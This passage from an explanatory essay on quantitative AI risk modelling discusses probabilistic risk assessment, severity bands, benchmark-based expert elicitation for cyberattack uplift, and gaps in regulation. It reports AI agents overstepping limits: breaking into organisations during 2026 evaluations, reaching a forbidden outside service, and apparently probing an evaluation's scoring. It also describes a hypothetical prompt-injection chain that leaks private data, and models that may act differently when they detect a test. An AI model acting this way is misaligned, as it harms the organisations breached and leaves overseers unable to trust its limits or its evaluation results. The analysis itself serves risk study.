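Another reader pointed out that neither side has a baseline for the risk from AI if nobody intervenes. An asteroid has a definite chance of hitting the Earth without intervention, so a government can compare that with the chance after intervening. But AI companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of selling them, so a figure such as Carlsmith's 5% already includes a guess about how people will respond. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which a single total cannot show. The 272 experts came closer by also estimating the risks under pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Even then, they gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

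Explicit numbers are most useful for comparing and revising opinions. "A significant risk" can mean 0.4% to one person and 15% to another, and neither would notice the disagreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Carlsmith's table lets a critic accept his first four premises, reject the fifth, and say what evidence would settle it, which is much harder to do with a single percentage from a survey.

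The choice of outcome also matters. In late 2026, two analysts of nuclear and climate risk complained in Breakthrough Journal that the debate focuses on extinction and neglects more plausible disasters. They cited a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. They recommended examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind each estimate. For a narrower event, such as a cyberattack that disables a power grid, some of the steps have happened before, and analysts can test some of them.

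## Quantified risk models for AI systems

Some analysts have tried to build AI risk estimates from individual steps, as reactor engineers do. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree whose top event was a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI that had repeatedly improved itself. They took its branches from the existing literature and offered it as a basis for later calculation, since no such system existed to test. The models of 2025 and 2026 concern systems that people can test, but only a few of the numbers come from those tests.

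### Listing the hazards of a whole system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of PRA for general-purpose AI. Reactor analysts can divide a power supply into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. A capable system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. The method therefore starts from a checklist of what a system can do and where it could cause harm.

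The checklist has four categories. Capabilities are general abilities, such as planning, and domain knowledge covers subjects such as biology. Affordances are the system's connections to the world, such as Internet access. Impact domains are where harm occurs, from a person's body to a country's institutions. Each category divides into narrower aspects and finally into specific hazards.

The assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time and imagines it at the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays the same, to find the point at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. The assessor looks for harm from success, as when a system carries out a dangerous plan well, and harm from failure, as when it misreads a medical case. More thorough versions also examine how pairs of aspects interact. Twenty aspects would form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto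 and colleagues advise choosing the larger combinations from known or imagined threats instead of examining them all.

They chose breadth over depth, and described the result as "a mediocre answer to the right question". The specific hazards on the list are examples, and assessors must add their own. A checklist makes assessors less likely to forget a whole area, but they will still miss any unlisted hazard that none of them thinks of.

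### One pathway from cause to risk level

The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm, working forward from the system as in an event tree or backward from the harm as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to the information it consults. Someone plants a document containing misleading data or hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it during a routine task and takes an unintended action, such as sending private data to an outsider.

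The paper gives no probabilities for this chain, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose that within a year there is a 50% chance that somebody plants such a document and the system takes it in. There is a 30% chance that the system then acts on it, and a 5% chance that the resulting leak does at least $10 million of damage. The probability of the whole sequence is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0075

or 1 in 133. The assessor does not report that figure but places it in a band, here 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Damage of $10 million is the threshold for the lowest of six severity levels. A table converts the two into a risk level of 3, on a scale from 0 to 9.

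Of the three inputs, only the 30% could come from a measurement. Developers employ red teams to attack their systems on purpose, and the teams' success rate would be partial evidence for that step. Assessors have to judge the other two inputs, because the 50% depends on how many people want to attack the system, and the 5% depends on what the leaked data are worth and how quickly somebody notices the leak. If they chose 10% instead of 5%, the overall probability would be 1 in 67, which is in the next band and has a risk level of 4.

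### How the bands work

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because exact probabilities would suggest a precision that nobody has. The severity levels also cover money, jobs, the environment and politics, but the scale was built on deaths:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Comparison offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
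| 4 | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | A third world war |

The thresholds above level 1 are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The widening gaps are meant to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, but they were chosen for convenience rather than based on findings about AI.

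Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, down to 1 in 100 million. The last band starts at 1 in a trillion, so the probabilities in between have no band. For the worst severity level, the risk level falls from 6 to 0 across this gap. An assessor who put the chance of half a billion deaths at 1 in a billion would find no risk level for it.

Combining the two scales also hides differences between risks. A 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths both have a risk level of 6. Their expected deaths are similar, at 7 and 5, but Kaplan and Garrick objected to merging probability and severity in this way.

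### What the assessor delivers

The assessor produces three documents. The report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. A matrix counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, which shows much of the detail that a single level hides. The log records each scenario with its evidence, assumptions and reasoning, so that a critic can dispute one step without guessing how the total was reached. Reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* badly needed such a record but did not have one.

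Reactor analysts add up the frequencies of all their accident sequences, but the report card shows only the worst scenario. Suppose an assessor finds 100 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 500 chance of killing at least 700 people. Each scenario has a risk level of 5, so the report card also shows 5. The chance that at least one of them happens is 18%, which would be level 7. The scenarios aren't added together because the categories overlap and some would be counted twice. If members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the highest of their estimates is used. This raises the reported risk rather than lowering it, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

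In 2025 the method was a spreadsheet undergoing its first user tests, and the team had yet to publish its planned case studies. The team conceded that risk levels for unprecedented events "may not be perfectly reproducible". We won't know how much results differ between teams until several have assessed the same system independently.

### From a test score to the probability of one step

A narrower approach is to estimate how much AI adds to the risk from one kind of misuse. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), mostly from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried this for criminal attacks on a large company's computers. Their scenario had six parts: the number of criminal groups, their attempts per year, the probabilities of three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack.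 The pilot covered one step, the creation and use of malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that a group without AI had a 25% chance of success at this step.

The team connected this step to Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer security exercises. Cybench lists the time the fastest human team needed for each exercise, which gives a measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five exercises with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked security experts to assume that it was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

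The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The panels for NUREG-1150 had several weeks. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

| AI help available to the criminals | Chance of success at this step | Compared with no AI |
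|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | |
| Models available at the time | 30–35% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| A model that solves the benchmark's hardest tasks | 40–65% | 1.6 to 2.6 times |

If the rest of the scenario stays the same, the expected damage rises in the same proportion. But the experts were assuming that the criminals could use the model's full abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by having their own copy. If only half the groups managed that, and those that did had a 65% chance, the average would be

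0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 25% = 45%

A developer's safeguards therefore affect the result about as much as the model's ability does, but the pilot did not estimate how well those safeguards work. Murray and colleagues stressed how widely the experts disagreed, and concluded that benchmarks need to resemble the steps of a risk model more closely. A security exercise has a known solution and no defender, so the experts had to judge for themselves what a good score would mean in a real attack.

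### Nine models of computer attacks

Later in 2025 the same group applied the method to whole scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack, all based on one formula:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers divided the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, using case studies and reports on real attacks. They then estimated how the factors would change for AI models with given scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they repeatedly sampled the resulting ranges by computer to produce a distribution for the damage.

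Small increases in several risk factors can multiply into a large increase in risk. In a hypothetical case, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1, to about $41 million. An evaluator who measured only the probability of success would see it rise from 5% to 6%.

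In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. A system able to do every task in both benchmarks increased it much further. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The team advised against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them mainly so that specialists could dispute specific ones.

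In a Delphi study covering only one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI systems, which would worry a developer or regulator most.

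### Language models in place of experts

To cover the other scenarios, the team had language models play the part of security experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often expected AI to have much less effect on quantities. They estimated a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. They also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for very capable AI, which is worrying because human experts' ranges are usually too narrow already.

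*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, lists four tests that the researchers ran on the simulated experts beforehand. Two checked whether the answers tracked the difficulty of benchmark tasks and whether the estimated help from AI rose with that difficulty. A third checked whether the answers moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger, and the fourth compared the trends with those of human groups.

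Only the test of task difficulty compares answers with a known fact, the time human teams needed. The other tests show that the estimates are consistent and change in sensible directions, but an estimator could pass them even if every estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. A stronger test would use questions about real attacks whose outcomes the researchers know and the language models have not seen, much like Cooke's seed questions.

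### What remained unsolved in 2026

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts. Several co-authors, including Murray and Wisakanto, had built the models described above, so they had little reason to exaggerate the models' weaknesses.

One of these weaknesses is that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose the four factors in the damage formula each have a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 3. If they are independent, the damage has an error factor of 9 and its mean is 2.4 times its median. If they all rise and fall together, the error factor is 81 and the mean is 35 times the median. The true relationship is probably in between, but measuring it is laborious because five inputs have 10 pairs to assess and ten inputs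 have 45.

Jackson and several co-authors had proposed a different design, a Bayesian network, which represents such dependencies directly. Each factor is a node in a diagram, with a table giving its probability for every combination of the factors that influence it. The tables double in size with each added yes-or-no condition, so a node that depends on ten of them needs 1,024 entries, and experts would have to supply most of these. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

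The workshop found no objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is large enough. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, since they cover only the scenarios somebody chose to model. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to build first, but it can't show that a system is safe.

Better data may be hard to get. Reports of computer attacks seldom record whether the attackers used AI. As attackers come to use AI routinely, attacks without it will become rare, and analysts will lose the baseline they need to measure its effect. They would then have to rely on trials that give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group none. Such trials can also test single steps of a risk model, a form of partial validation that Jackson and colleagues recommended.

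Nobody can check the totals against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Modellers can instead vary each input to see how much the total changes, or compare several models with different structures. Two models might disagree widely about the yearly damage and still agree on which of three defences would reduce it most. The Lewis Committee trusted rankings more than absolute figures for similar reasons. Agreement between models is less convincing if they all used the same benchmarks or simulated experts.

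The participants also wanted outside evaluators to check developers' risk models, and thought that no organisation should audit a company to which it sells other services. They did not agree on how often a risk model needs revision, but most thought that events such as a more capable AI system or a new kind of attack should prompt one.

### Which numbers the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a PRA. Companies that sign it and offer the most advanced models must carry out risk modelling and risk estimation using "state of the art" methods. The code does not define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it is.

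California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no maximum probability for such a catastrophe. Aviation standards define catastrophic failures and also limit their probability, which for some aircraft systems must be below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can calculate whether a design meets that limit, but AI developers have no comparable limit to meet.

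Developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds. The company promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, a phrase that two evaluators could easily interpret differently. The approach also gives no estimate of how much the safeguards lower the risk.

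Companies can also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases aren't meant to produce probabilities, although a developer could cite a risk model's results as evidence in one. The rules and frameworks push developers towards analysing scenarios, but none of their thresholds specifies an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

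### The incidents of 2026

Accident precursors gave reactor analysts some of the data they lacked, and several events of 2026 might do the same for AI:

- In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the company moved to contain them after tracing the attack to its own systems on 20 July.
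- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In August it announced a halt to its external cybersecurity evaluations.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service that it was not supposed to use, and OpenAI stopped the training run, as Press Trust of India reported that month.

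In each case an AI system acted outside the limits that people had set, and the developer stepped in later. Whether such an incident counts as a precursor depends on what else would have had to happen to cause a catastrophe. AI has no agreed end point like core damage, and no event tree showing which safeguards would still have to fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the July attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Analysts could disagree about whether that was the start of a loss of control or elaborate cheating that would have ended with the test.

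The estimated annual risk depends largely on the probability an analyst assigns to each incident having become a catastrophe. If the analyst counts five incidents in a year and gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, the sum is 1 in 200 per year. If each has a 1 in a million chance, the sum is 1 in 200,000, and there is nothing in the incidents themselves to show which figure is more accurate.

### What a precursor calculation would still need

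Tests can measure how often the first step occurs. With a model's safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. It resembles the 3% failure rate of the backup generators in the first section, since it is a count of failures over a known number of attempts. To turn it into a yearly frequency of catastrophe, an analyst would have to calculate

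runs per year × 0.082 × P(safeguards fail) × P(catastrophe if they fail)

and the test supplies only the second term. It may not supply even that for ordinary use. The situations in a test can differ from those that users create, and the workshop participants worried that AI models may recognise an evaluation and behave differently.

The number of runs measures exposure, as reactor-years do for nuclear plants. Developers could compile it from their usage records, but they would first have to choose a unit. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the July attack. That is a failure rate of more than half if each agent is a trial, but a single failure if the whole evaluation is one trial. The agents were exchanging messages, so their actions were not independent, and counting them separately would repeat the mistake of treating three flooded reactors at Fukushima as three unrelated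 accidents.

The probability that the remaining safeguards fail matters even more. In a million runs like those in the test, about 82,000 would include an unsanctioned action. Safeguards that miss 1 in 1,000 of these would let 82 through, and safeguards that miss 1 in 100,000 would let through about one. Developers can estimate this failure probability by testing the safeguards, which they can do far more often than a utility can start a diesel generator. About 30,000 attempts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

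An agent that gets past one safeguard may be more likely to get past the next, so a realistic test has to challenge all of them together, using a system that is trying to get past them.

Lastly, AI systems don't stay the same for long enough to measure rare failures. Oak Ridge's first precursor study covered eleven years, during which most American reactors changed slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Detecting a drop in the rate of a common failure from 8% to 4% would take about 550 runs of each model, which is easy to arrange. But the 30,000 attempts needed for a rare failure would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model or the safeguard enough to affect the result.

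Jackson and colleagues wrote that the near misses and precursors that might help validate AI risk models "are not well documented". They recommended that a trusted third party collect reports, citing NASA's confidential aviation reporting system. Laws may also produce more data, since New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents from January 2027. Such reports would improve the count of failures, but to calculate a failure rate, analysts would also need developers to report how many runs ended without a failure.
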